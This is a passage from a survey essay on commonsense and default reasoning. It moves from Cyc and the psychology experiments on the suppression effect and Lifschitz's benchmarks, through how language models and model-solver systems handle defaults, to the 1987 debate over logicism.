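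Few outsiders could try Cyc, so its failure to spread doesn't by itself show that its knowledge was useless. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system was closed. OpenCyc, a free version, contained only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

### Knowing facts and using them

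Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as an ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for practical goals. They think the whole field, including Cyc and naive physics, wrongly concentrated on collecting that knowledge and neglected its use. In the resulting "fact calculators", a person chooses the question, supplies the axioms and presses a button, and the conclusion does not affect what the program does next.

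Brachman and Levesque argue that people need common sense mainly when something unexpected interrupts a routine. A driver who finds her usual road to work closed must notice that the routine has failed, recall the few facts that matter, settle on a reasonable plan, and recognise when the problem needs more careful thought. A list of facts about roads, however long, doesn't determine when to do any of this. Brachman and Levesque therefore want researchers to study memory, attention, learning and goals together with knowledge.

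Brachman and Levesque's diagnosis fits the history of the egg problem, in which logicians derived what would happen to the egg but did not build a system that could cook. It is less fair to McCarthy, whose advice taker was supposed to act on its conclusions. He and Hayes had only postponed the question of how to use knowledge, though much of the field never returned to it. Brachman and Levesque offer a research programme, not a working system, so it remains uncertain how far using knowledge better could make up for gaps in it.

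### A shared knowledge base

More than 50 researchers met at an AI conference in 2025 to discuss what should come after Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues report wide agreement that AI still needs a large body of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. They want it to be open-source, with a permissive licence, and managed by a nonprofit foundation. Engineers would install a module of knowledge as easily as a software library, and each piece would carry its source and the context in which it holds. They plan to organise the collection around practical tasks, which would also make it easier to test whether the knowledge helps.

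They expect language models to draft much of the formal knowledge and people to check it. That could greatly reduce the labour, but the proposal depends on combining modules by many authors. Knowledge written in one formalism is still hard to use in another, and even a single word can be ambiguous. For example, "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol". Cycorp had tried larger teams of writers, and even though these writers shared an employer, a language and a set of tools, Lenat and Marcus say that total output generally fell, partly because the work became less coherent.

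## How people reason with exceptions

Logicians tested their systems against their own intuitions, but psychologists have asked people with no stake in any formalism, usually university students, to judge similar inferences. Their answers support some parts of nonmonotonic logic much better than others.

### The suppression task

*Modus ponens* is the inference from "if A then B" and A to B. In *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, Cariani and Rips cite a review in which 89 to 100 per cent of adults accepted it, depending on the study. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she does have one. Virtually everyone concluded that she will study late in the library. When Byrne added "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 per cent did. Psychologists call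 this drop the *suppression effect*. Classical logic is monotonic, so the added premise can't invalidate the conclusion.

The effect depends on what the added sentence is about. Suppose participants are told that if it was raining, Alicia got wet, and that it was raining. If we add "If Alicia forgot her umbrella, Alicia got wet", only about half of them still conclude that she got wet. If we instead add "If she fell into the pond, Alicia got wet", the share who draw that conclusion hardly differs from when nothing is added. The two additions have the same logical form, but the umbrella reminds people of something that could keep Alicia dry in the rain, while the pond is just another way to get wet.

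The pattern reverses for the invalid inference from "Alicia got wet" to "it was raining". People often accept this inference, but mentioning the pond makes them less willing to, while mentioning the umbrella doesn't. Cariani and Rips warn that there is much less evidence on this inference than on modus ponens.

Perhaps the participants were only estimating what probably happened. Cariani and Rips therefore told their own participants that a conclusion follows only if it must be true whenever the premises are, and people still suppressed the inference. Their three groups had only 15 or 16 students each, though every student judged 48 arguments. The choice of answers also matters, since in one experiment by other researchers, suppression disappeared when people were given additional answers about the second conditional.

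### Four explanations

Byrne explained the effect with *mental models*, a theory that people reason by imagining possibilities rather than by applying formal rules. The sentence about the library makes people imagine that she has an essay to write but the library is closed, which is a counterexample to the conclusion. Neth and Beller, in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning* (1999), traced the effect to people's knowledge of which conditions are sufficient for a result and which are necessary. They established what people knew about the conditions in a separate experiment, then used those materials to reproduce the effect.

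The probabilistic school, led by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, takes "if A then B" to mean that B is probable given A. Suppose a reader first thinks that someone with an essay to write has a 95 per cent chance of studying in the library. The added sentence then makes the reader suspect a one-in-three chance that the library is closed. The probability falls to about 63 per cent, and the reader may no longer assert the conclusion. This theory deals naturally with degrees of confidence, but it needs a separate account of why the sentence raised that suspicion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guy Politzer and Jean-François Bonnefon warn psychologists against adopting probability too quickly, because there are several other ways to measure uncertainty.

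Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explain suppression with a nonmonotonic logic. They distinguish reasoning *to* an interpretation, in which people decide what the premises mean and what kind of inference the task calls for, from reasoning *from* it. In the notation of logic programming, the first conditional becomes

library ← essay, not ab

She studies in the library if she has an essay and nothing abnormal prevents it. No rule gives a reason to believe ab, so by the closed-world assumption it is false, and the conclusion follows. The sentence about opening hours adds a way for things to go wrong:

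ab ← not open

Stenning and van Lambalgen apply the closed-world assumption to abnormalities but not to "the library is open", which can remain undecided. Then ab is undecided too, and so is whether she will study there. (If we also assumed that "open" is false, we would conclude that she won't study there, which is not what most people say.)

The same method accounts for Alicia. The pond adds a second rule for getting wet but no abnormality, so we still conclude from the rain that she got wet. The method also explains the invalid inference. If rain is the only listed cause of getting wet and we assume the list is complete, we conclude that someone who is wet has been in the rain. Adding the pond to the list removes that conclusion.

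This is the best fit between a nonmonotonic logic and an experiment so far, but it depends heavily on how the sentences are translated into the logic. Writing both sentences about the library as ordinary defaults produces no suppression. In Reiter's logic, System P and rational closure, "essay, so normally library" still yields the conclusion when we add "open, so normally library". Marco Ragni, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and colleagues have compared several nonmonotonic systems on suppression problems, and any such comparison tests the translation as well as the logic. People translate the sentences differently because they know that a closed library keeps students out and that a pond doesn't keep rain off.

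Cariani and Rips don't use a nonmonotonic logic. On their account, "if she has an essay, she will study in the library" is true if she studies there in every situation under consideration in which she has an essay. At first nobody is considering situations in which the library is closed. The added sentence brings them into consideration, and the reader can no longer accept the conclusion. Inference is monotonic as long as the range of situations stays fixed. The account resembles Morgan's claim that people revise their picture of the world and then apply ordinary logic to it.

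The suppression effect therefore shows that people withdraw conclusions when they receive more information, but it doesn't show that they use a nonmonotonic logic. All four theories predict that the library sentence will reduce acceptance and the pond sentence will not, so another experiment that only reproduces this difference can't be used to choose between them.

### Lifschitz's benchmark problems

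In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems for nonmonotonic reasoning, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Any future formalism was supposed to give the same answers. The simplest problem concerns two heavy blocks, A and B. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, but A is not. The benchmark answer is that B is on the table, because an exception to a default should not affect other cases.

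In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) gave 80 psychology students everyday versions of four benchmark problems. In one, electric drills are normally stored in the utility cabinet, but a Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where to expect a Black & Decker drill. Participants wrote their own answers and could reply "can't tell".

Overall, 58.5 per cent of the answers matched the benchmark. In 10 per cent, the object followed the exception, as if the second drill were also on the workbench. A further 17.6 per cent were "can't tell", and the rest gave some other answer. How often people applied the default depended on what they knew about the exception:

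| What people knew about the exception | No added similarities | Described as similar to the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it broke the rule | 76% | 52.5% |
| Where it actually was | 60.5% | 45% |

None of the standard logics predicts these differences, since learning where one drill is tells us nothing, according to them, about another.

Another problem adds that heavy blocks are normally red and that B isn't red. The benchmark answer is still that B is on the table, but people applied the default less often than in the other three problems. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find something atypical in one way expect it to be atypical in others. Lifschitz's answer treats the two defaults as independent, whereas under rational closure the conclusion about B doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow that a penguin has wings. This behavior is called the "drowning problem",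 but it may resemble how some people reason.

### Exceptions with a reason

Elio and Pelletier then asked which similarities matter. For *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (1996), they tested 72 people and used the answers of 69, in three groups of 23. In one problem, medical journals are usually in the Health Sciences library, but the medical journal *Cardiac News* is in a reading room in the Department of Medicine. They asked participants where another medical journal, *Drug Developments*, is.

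One group learned nothing else about the journals. Another learned that both come from Canada, appear monthly and have light-blue covers. The third learned that both are among the university's most expensive journals, that copies have gone missing, and that graduate students in medicine consult them every day. Across all the problems, the groups applied the default 70, 54 and 45 per cent of the time, respectively. When the shared features could explain the exception, people answered "can't tell" in 21 per cent of cases, slightly more often than they concluded that the object was a second exception (19 per cent).

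Features like the blue covers considerably reduced use of the default, even though other participants had judged such features irrelevant. Elio and Pelletier allow that the features may have been relevant, or that people may reject a default whenever they have information that could support another prediction. The gap between 54 and 45 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that explanations matter than the fall from 70 to 45.

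The participants seem to have constructed a rule that frequently stolen journals are kept in reading rooms, using a single exception and what they knew about libraries. Default logic would also give the cautious answer if a defender added that rule, but nobody gave it to the participants. Elio and Pelletier propose that a reasoner should construct such rules deliberately, by explaining why the known exception broke the original rule and then checking whether the explanation applies to the new case. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) extends this research to beliefs that conflict with new information. Its three experiments cover explanations people devise themselves, explanations the experimenters supply, and specific cases in place of general rules.

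People also apply defaults differently to natural kinds and man-made classes. In a second study, Elio and Pelletier gave 64 people problems with the same form as the ostrich problem, in which birds normally fly but ostriches don't. Some problems were about natural kinds (trees and snakes) and others about man-made classes (cigarette taxes and medieval musical instruments). In one tree problem, a conifer belongs to a group whose species mostly have sweet sap, although most conifers have bitter sap. For the question corresponding to "Do birds other than ostriches fly?", about 70 per cent applied the default to natural kinds. For man-made classes, 69 per cent did so when the text didn't give the size of each class, but only 41 to 47 per cent when it did. Elio and Pelletier suggest that seeing the numbers made people think about how much man-made things vary. A logic based only on the form of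 the rules would treat all these problems alike.

Elio and Pelletier's pilot data also include the Nixon diamond. The benchmark answer is that we can't conclude whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist, but half the participants reached a conclusion anyway, split equally between "hawk" and "pacifist". Participants also agreed that Republican Quakers are politically active, which is the floating conclusion that Horty thought a sceptic could refuse. This result doesn't conflict with the caution people showed in Horty's yacht example, because there a wrong conclusion would mean losing a deposit. Researchers have since given the same benchmark patterns to language models.

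### Testing System P

Other psychologists have tested the general rules of System P rather than particular answers, mostly with favourable results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rui Da Silva Neves and colleagues (2002), Gerhard Schurz (2005), and Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter (2005) reported results that favour Cautious Monotony, the rule that learning something we already expected doesn't remove our other conclusions. Da Silva Neves and colleagues also found support for Rational Monotony, the stronger rule that Stalnaker challenged with his example of three composers. Salem Benferhat and colleagues (2005) found mixed results for such rules.

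Agreement with Cautious Monotony is by itself weak evidence that people reason nonmonotonically, because a person who reasoned monotonically would agree with it too. Suppose someone expects rain and expects the racehorse Fireball to win, and still expects the win once the rain begins. She may be following the rule, or she may never give up a conclusion. An experiment has to show that the same person keeps conclusions in cases like this and drops them in others.

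Asking people for probabilities allows a sharper test. Suppose the chance of rain is 90 per cent and the chance that Fireball wins is 80 per cent. Out of 100 such nights, it rains on 90, and Fireball wins on 70 to 80 of those. The chance of a win given rain is therefore between 70/90 and 80/90, or about 78 to 89 per cent. If we know nothing about the chance of rain, the chance of a win given rain could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Someone who understands the difference should give a narrow range in the first case and a wide one in the second. Pfeifer and Kleiter's *mental probability logic* uses constraints of this kind to connect System P with human reasoning.

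Benferhat and colleagues also asked whether people's answers fit rational closure or lexicographic closure better. In the earlier example, a flightless penguin keeps its wings under lexicographic closure but not under rational closure. The results leaned towards lexicographic closure but were not conclusive. Together with Elio and Pelletier's finding about the block that isn't red, they suggest that people may not follow one policy for all exceptional objects.

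### Is the narrower class decisive?

Logicians found specificity the most obvious principle, but the evidence that people follow it is mixed. Schurz found that it influenced people's reasoning, but Marilyn Ford and David Billington (2000) did not. Ford (2005), in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, points out that the usual example is a poor test. Everyone knows that penguins never fly, so people can answer from memory without comparing rules.

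Ford and Billington therefore used invented plants and animals. Given that all zillos are small, that small plants are usually found in deserts, and that Garffi is a zillo, all 19 students concluded that Garffi is likely to be found in deserts. When both rules had exceptions, 17 of 19 still drew the expected conclusion. But when the problem had the same structure as the penguin case, only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another gave the answer that specificity requires. Hewson and Vogel had reported a similar contrast in *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* (1994). Their participants were somewhat willing to chain defaults together but did not follow the predictions about specificity.

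Ford interviewed participants and found a variety of mistakes. Some participants counted the arguments on each side, including arguments that weren't there. Some preferred whichever argument contained the word "all". Others took "X are usually Y" as evidence that a particular X is not Y, because "usually" implies there may be exceptions. Several forgot one of the premises.

The people who gave the expected answer for a good reason had noticed that one argument was logically weaker than the other; they didn't mention specificity. If all penguins are birds and birds usually fly, there may still be no penguins that fly, because penguins may all belong to the minority of birds that don't. But if penguins usually don't fly, it must be true that most penguins don't. Ford tested this ability separately with questions such as this one: if all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends, and Tom's friends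 are usually Fred's friends, could it be that none of Jim's friends are Fred's? The answer is yes. Only 4 of 17 undergraduates answered both this and a companion question correctly, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. People who answered both correctly tended to favour the expected answer in problems like the penguin case.

Logical strength and specificity can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Maria is a lawyer and a member of a club. Most members of the club are vegetarians, and no vegetarian eats beef. All lawyers are graduates, and graduates usually eat beef. Specificity doesn't apply, because neither lawyers nor club members are a subset of the other. But it is certain that most club members don't eat beef, while it is possible that no lawyers eat it, so the argument from club membership is stronger. Ford formalized this idea in System LS, which includes the rules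 of System P and adds levels of strength.

These samples are very small. If 7 of 19 students give a particular answer, the proportion who would give it in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 59 per cent. This is enough to refute the claim that nearly everyone finds specificity obvious, but not to show that most people reject it. The effect of wording is also uncertain, since Elio and Pelletier said after their 1993 study that they didn't know whether participants had paid any attention to the word "normally".

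Background knowledge is harder to deal with, because removing it changes the task. A problem about penguins partly tests what people remember about penguins. Using made-up zillos instead prevents this, but it also prevents people from asking why a rule has exceptions, as they did with the medical journals. Someone who reasons badly about zillos may still reason well about a mall she has visited many times.

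### Whether human practice sets the standard

Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Renée Elio concluded from their work that default reasoning has no external standard of correctness, so its correct answers are those that ordinary people, taken as a whole, actually give. Deduction does have such a standard, since an inference is correct if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, however well people reason. On this view, an experiment in which people depart from Lifschitz's answers is evidence against those answers.

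*What should default reasoning be, by default?* also argues that theorists' own intuitions are a bad substitute for data. Theorists may overlook an ambiguity in a predicate, or assume without checking that they know what ordinary statements about typical cases mean. The paper rejects the defence that human performance is irrelevant because the theory describes an ideal reasoner, as Moore had said autoepistemic logic does.

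Ford agrees that logicians should study people but denies that people's answers define correctness. People make mistakes in deduction, so it would be surprising if they made none with defaults. They may seem good at everyday reasoning only because they jump to conclusions and retract them easily. Preferring an argument because it contains the word "all" is a mistake, even if most people make it. Ford therefore follows the minority who can justify their answers.

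Deferring to people as a whole is also difficult in practice. When half of them reach a conclusion about a Republican Quaker but split equally over what it is, a logic has no common answer to reproduce. The participants in the 1993 study also didn't think machines should always reason as they did. On the problem about the block that isn't red, 27.5 per cent of the answers about what a robot should conclude were "can't tell", compared with 15 per cent when people answered for themselves.

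Wheeler (2008), in *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, proposes judging a logic by how well its structure matches its subject and by what we want to do with the result, rather than by popular opinion or laws of thought. He compares choosing a logic to choosing a geometry. Whether a program for classifying satellite images should use a geometry that distinguishes types of triangle depends on the images and on what the classification is for.

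By that test, Pelletier and Elio are wrong about many defaults, because there is often an external standard where they say there is none. We can go to the library and see where *Drug Developments* is. If people who look for reasons behind exceptions find more journals than people who ignore them, looking for reasons is the better method, however many people use it. Pelletier and Elio's argument is much stronger for defaults that rest on convention. Whether the builder of McCarthy's bird cage may assume that the bird can fly depends on what customers and builders take for granted, which we can learn only by studying them.

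## Common-sense inference learned from text

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Nobody gives it the rule that birds fly, ranks its defaults or chooses a logic for it. Yet a recent model told that Tweety is a bird will usually agree that Tweety probably flies, and will withdraw the conclusion if told that Tweety is a penguin. Lenat had argued that a program couldn't learn by reading until people had written down much of common sense for it. Language models learned by reading without that preparation, which shows that much of the labour was avoidable.

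Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate two abilities behind such answers. One is drawing on broad common-sense knowledge, as when someone hears that John put his hand in a fire and concludes that his hand is hurt. The other is pure default reasoning, which uses only the stated premises. A question about penguins can't show which ability a model used, because the model may have learned that penguins don't fly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken therefore asked some questions in invented words. For example, if zarpies live in the ocean and Sue is a zarpie, can we reasonably infer that Sue lives in the ocean?

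### Twenty patterns of inference

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024, including the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. They used 20 patterns from the literature, among them the penguin, the Nixon diamond and Lifschitz's heavy blocks. Each pattern had 20 ordinary versions and 20 in invented words. The models answered only "yes" or "no". Answers counted as correct if they matched those that experts accept, which often differ from what Elio and Pelletier's participants said.

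On 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 and the best version of GPT-4 93.5. Gemma 2 9B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 92.7. Scores on the ordinary and invented versions had a correlation of 0.95, so the best models were not just recalling facts about birds.

Middling scores are harder to interpret. Kirkpatrick and Sterken treat 50 per cent as chance, but "yes" is the right answer for at least 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always said "yes" would score about 80 per cent. A second experiment suggests that many models did lean towards "yes". It asked whether a conclusion follows *deductively*, first from a generic and then from a statement about all members of the class. These are the average results for the simplest pattern:

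| Premises | Question | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute; Chuck is a cat | Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute; Chuck is a cat | Does it deductively follow? | No | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute; Chuck is a cat | Does it deductively follow? | Yes | 74.8% |

Most answers to all three questions were "yes". The models may have treated "cats" as "all cats", ignored the word "deductively", or answered "yes" regardless of the question. These averages don't distinguish between the three explanations.

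Kirkpatrick and Sterken also told the models to reason step by step before answering, expecting this to help. Accuracy instead fell by an average of 11.14 percentage points among the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent. Three of them, Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models, lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without these three, the average drop was about 5.6 points. The two Llama 2 models had started at 78 and 80 per cent, so their drop may partly reflect fewer automatic "yes" answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a third of a point, and both versions of GPT-4o improved.

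Kirkpatrick and Sterken found several recurring mistakes in the written reasoning of three models. Some answers treated an exception as refuting a generic, and others applied the standard of deductive proof to questions about reasonable inference. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, report a similar tendency to follow textbook logic in four newer open-weight models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In one of their problems, the premise is that 2 + 2 doesn't equal 5, and the question is whether it follows that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. The inference is valid in classical logic, but people generally reject it. On problems of this kind, which are not about defaults, the models almost never gave the everyday answer. Prompting them for everyday judgement moved their answers only part of the way towards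 it.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

A single question can show whether a model draws a default conclusion, but only a longer exchange can show whether it later withdraws that conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents a program that generates such exchanges. An exchange might begin with the rules that red objects are generally cubic and that cubic objects generally don't roll. The program then adds one fact at a time, which may support the current conclusion, defeat it or be irrelevant to it. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the program works out the right answer using Horty, Thomason and Touretzky's theory of inheritance.

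In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues reported results for nine models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B, four Gemma 4 models and two Llama 3.1 models. In chains of defaults, after GPT-5.1 had answered "yes", its next answer was right 97 per cent of the time if the next fact supported that answer, but only 3.5 per cent of the time if the fact defeated the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

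Not all models failed. After a defeating fact, Gemma 4 31B was right 91 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B was right 31 per cent of the time, but 87 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.1 in a comparable reasoning mode.

The scoring may also exaggerate the bias. The expected answer after a defeating fact is normally "no". But if the fact only breaks one link in a chain of defaults, Reiter's logic would leave the conclusion open, and a model that changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown" would be marked wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the expected answer after only 20 per cent of them. It also kept its first answer in only 2 per cent of the cases where the right answer had changed by the end. Sadhu and colleagues did not give the exchanges to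 people, so we don't know how often people would make the same mistakes.

### Rules that interact

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from five families on larger sets of defaults, with arguments that attack and defend one another. In some of the 12 tasks, the model must identify which conclusions stand or explain why one fails. In others, it must find a change that would defeat or rescue a conclusion. A symbolic program checks the answers, mostly by computing Dung's grounded extension. The study included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones.

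Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, completed 34.5 per cent of the tasks, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 82.4 per cent. Scores even a year old are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But success still fell as the theories became more complex. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.1 per cent on the five simplest levels to 76.5 per cent on the five most complex, and GPT-OSS 120B fell from 45.2 to 16.0 per cent. Many wrong answers were nearly right. When asked to diagnose why a conclusion fails, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 93.6 per cent of the available partial credit but gave a fully correct answer only 57.5 per cent of the time.

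Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding answers that passed the symbolic check. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Even before this training, it scored above 92 per cent on two older tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly. Training on formal defaults did not improve its performance on Belief-R, which tests whether models revise earlier conclusions in ordinary language. It scored about 50 per cent both before and after, and almost never made a revision that the new evidence required.

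### Why learning was easier than writing

Cyc's knowledge still had gaps after people had spent decades encoding it by hand. Language models acquired a broader working knowledge of everyday life from text that people had written for other purposes. This is strong evidence that learning common sense from text was easier than encoding it by hand.

Part of the reason is that people rarely state what everyone knows, but they constantly write sentences that depend on it. Cyc's staff had to find these assumptions and write them down, which isn't necessary when training a network to predict words. If an assumption, such as that horses have heads, affects which words come next, training adjusts the network to reflect it, along with many exceptions nobody would have thought to list.

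The success of language models doesn't show that they follow Reiter's logic, System P or any other. These logics agree about Tweety, so a correct answer about Tweety doesn't show which of them a model resembles. In all of them, the order of the premises makes no difference, but when Kirkpatrick and Sterken reversed two premises, Code Llama 13B's accuracy on one pattern rose from 0 to about 80 per cent. The order of questions also affected Gemma 4 31B, which correctly classified 97 per cent of defeating facts as weakening the conclusion if it had just answered the main question, but only 26 per cent if the question about weakening came first. Kirkpatrick and Sterken describe the rules in such networks as learned dispositions to produce certain outputs, not as stored statements. Nobody can therefore look up and correct a model's default about birds, as an author could with a default theory.

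The logics are still useful as standards for judging answers. Researchers could call GPT-5.1's answers wrong only because they had a theory of which conclusions survive an exception. Disputes over that theory therefore become disputes over the scores, as when researchers disagree about whether a broken chain makes its conclusion false or merely unsupported. Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, accepts that language models may be intelligent without an underlying formal system of reasoning. He argues that people will still need to represent what the models do as reasoning that humans can follow, and that defeasible argument is the right form for it.

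### Combining a model with a solver

Other researchers let the model translate and leave the inference to a program. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes the knowledge-based AI of the 1980s as well-founded but inefficient, and neural networks as efficient but unsound. Combining them might keep the strengths of both.

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, built a system of this kind around answer set programming. A language model reads a problem in English and writes rules for it. A solver then computes the stable models and returns them, or an error message, to the model, which either accepts the result or rewrites the rules. The general instructions are the same for every kind of problem. Ishay and Lee tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and two from DeepSeek. These are the average scores on problems involving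 defaults:

| Test | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion hold in every stable model? | 59.0% | 90.5% |
| Does it hold in at least one? | 52.9% | 81.0% |
| Which of two conflicting rules wins, given stated priorities? | 84.7% | 82.4% |

The solver helped most with sceptical and credulous inference, which require working through several sets of beliefs. It did not help overall when the text already stated which rule had priority.

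Ishay and Lee also replaced the answer set solver with one for classical, monotonic logic. Scores on the first two tests fell to about 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent that guessing would give. On the first test, the combined system answered "unknown" 94.5 per cent of the time, because classical logic has no default assumption that exceptions are absent. As successor-state axioms show, an author can sometimes express a default in classical logic by stating that the listed exceptions are the only ones. The models evidently rarely did this without being told to, so a built-in "unless" makes rules easier for them to write, as it does for people.

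The solver guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the rules, and the rules may misstate the problem. Across all of Ishay and Lee's tests, 5 per cent of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37 per cent of those that DeepSeek V3 accepted. It can also be unclear whether the model or the solver found the answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines whether a model has already found the answer in its own reasoning before it writes the program meant to find it.

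### Labour, time and interactions

Language models can now write much of the theory that earlier projects left to people, at least in narrow subjects. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave models an empty file, a solver, 100 worked examples and one hour to write a theory for answering questions about pictures, such as whether a frisbee is yellow. On one set of questions about photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's theories were 98.8 per cent accurate, compared with 77.5 per cent for a theory written by people and 41.8 per cent for GPT-5's theories.

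This was an easier task than Cyc's. The researchers supplied the contents of each picture and the structure of each question as facts, so the models wrote only the rules for combining those facts. Every draft could also be tested against known answers. Nobody has a comparable list of answers for common sense as a whole, so people would still have to judge whether a general collection of machine-written defaults was right.

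Computing time has become less of an obstacle, partly because these systems avoid large theories. A language model doesn't search its whole store of knowledge for a proof that Tweety is abnormal. In Ishay and Lee's system, the model writes a small new program for each problem, much as Crawford and Etherington restricted their consistency check to a small context. Of the 258 final programs that failed on three sets of logic puzzles, only 9 ran out of time, and most of the others ran but gave a wrong solution or none. The worst-case results still apply to the solver, and a model that leaves out a relevant fact can quickly produce a wrong answer.

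Unwanted interactions between rules remain the hardest of the three problems. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, study how to correct a theory that birds fly after observing a penguin that doesn't. An exception for that one penguin would leave the theory wrong about the next, while an exception for all birds would lose many good predictions, so the useful exception covers penguins. Two of the six model systems they tested solved all 336 of their tasks, which come from genetics, but so did a simple search program. In the tasks that called for an exception, naming only the observed case was enough, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can choose the right class. Cooper and colleagues are now designing tasks that require an exception to cover the other relevant cases and no more. A single flightless penguin doesn't show whether the right class is penguins, young birds or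 birds with an injured wing, and choosing among them takes knowledge of birds that the theory doesn't contain.

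## Is reasoning a matter of logic at all?

Faster solvers and machine-written rules make defaults easier to use, but some critics think that no logic can describe everyday reasoning. Much of this dispute took place in 1987, when the journal *Computational Intelligence* published Drew McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason" with replies from other researchers. McDermott had helped found nonmonotonic logic. In a summary of his article, Reichgelt (1987) lists him with McCarthy, Hayes and Moore among those who had held the position he was now attacking.

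That position was logicism, and the argument for it has three premises:

- Common sense rests on beliefs that people can state.
- Most everyday inference from those beliefs is deduction, or becomes deduction once we add defaults.
- We can specify what the beliefs support before deciding how a reasoner will use them.

If all this is true, the right axioms and the right logic would give us a theory of common sense.

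### Can people state what they know?

Carl Hewitt of MIT thought McDermott had conceded too much by accepting that intelligence depends on a large store of knowledge. *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (Hewitt, 1986) tests the argument on organisations. A company's power usually depends more on management and execution than on knowledge, and it may have abilities that nobody has written down. If common sense includes abilities like these, a list of beliefs will leave them out.

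Nils Nilsson (1987), in a draft of *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more limited claim, that the most versatile machines will store knowledge as sentences. His main reason, which he credits to McCarthy, is that a machine can use a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw. Someone who learns that a bridge is closed can use this fact to plan a route, explain why a friend is late or advise a stranger, while the habit of driving home by a certain road has fewer uses. Nilsson acknowledges that several successful AI programs don't store their knowledge in sentences.

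Hewitt also argued that the beliefs people can state will contradict each other. Experts build small, idealised theories for particular purposes. One theory may imply that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is safe on a certain date, and another that it isn't. Deduction is useful within each theory but can't settle which one to trust. Hewitt thought that settling this takes debate and negotiation. He thought nonmonotonic logics had the same limitation, because they complete a set of axioms and then deduce from the result. That is a fair description of circumscription, but Pollock's and Dung's systems represent conflicts between arguments directly. Even in those systems, someone has to supply the reasons for trusting one theory over the other.

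### How much of thought is deduction?

McDermott agreed that programs need a great deal of knowledge, but he objected to the plan of writing it all down before writing the programs. Without a program, the obvious way to determine what conclusions a set of sentences supports is to ask what we can deduce from it. The plan therefore makes sense only if deduction accounts for much of thought, and McDermott came to believe that it doesn't.

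Someone who finds an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty guesses at the cause rather than deducing it. McDermott also considered how a person works out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, using what she knows about shapes, sizes and materials. *Searching Beyond Reason* (Bobrow and Stefik, 1987) explains why stating all these facts in logic would not be enough. Logic can test whether each step is valid, but it provides no way to generate possible solutions, choose the next step or decide which of two solutions is better.

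Adding defaults might turn some of these guesses into deductions, but McDermott rejected that defence. No program can compute the consequences of every theory with defaults, and the Yale shooting problem had shown that such a theory may not yield the conclusion its author wants. He also considered adding a *metatheory*, a second theory about how to use the first, but wrote that if a metatheory may contain anything at all, writing one amounts to programming.

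Israel began his reply, *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), by asking what logicism is, and the force of McDermott's criticism depends on the answer. McCarthy's *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) describes it as a way to build programs that represent knowledge in logic and use logical inference to choose their actions. Such programs could also use other methods.

Nilsson replied that logicists consider sound inference only one component of reasoning. Sound inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Circumscription can, but its results are exactly defined. He added that an extra premise can turn a guess into a deduction. For example, we can deduce from one green emerald that all emeralds are green if we already know that all emeralds have the same colour and that nothing has two colours. This is correct, but the difficult step is then accepting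 that all emeralds have the same colour, and we did not deduce that premise from looking at emeralds.

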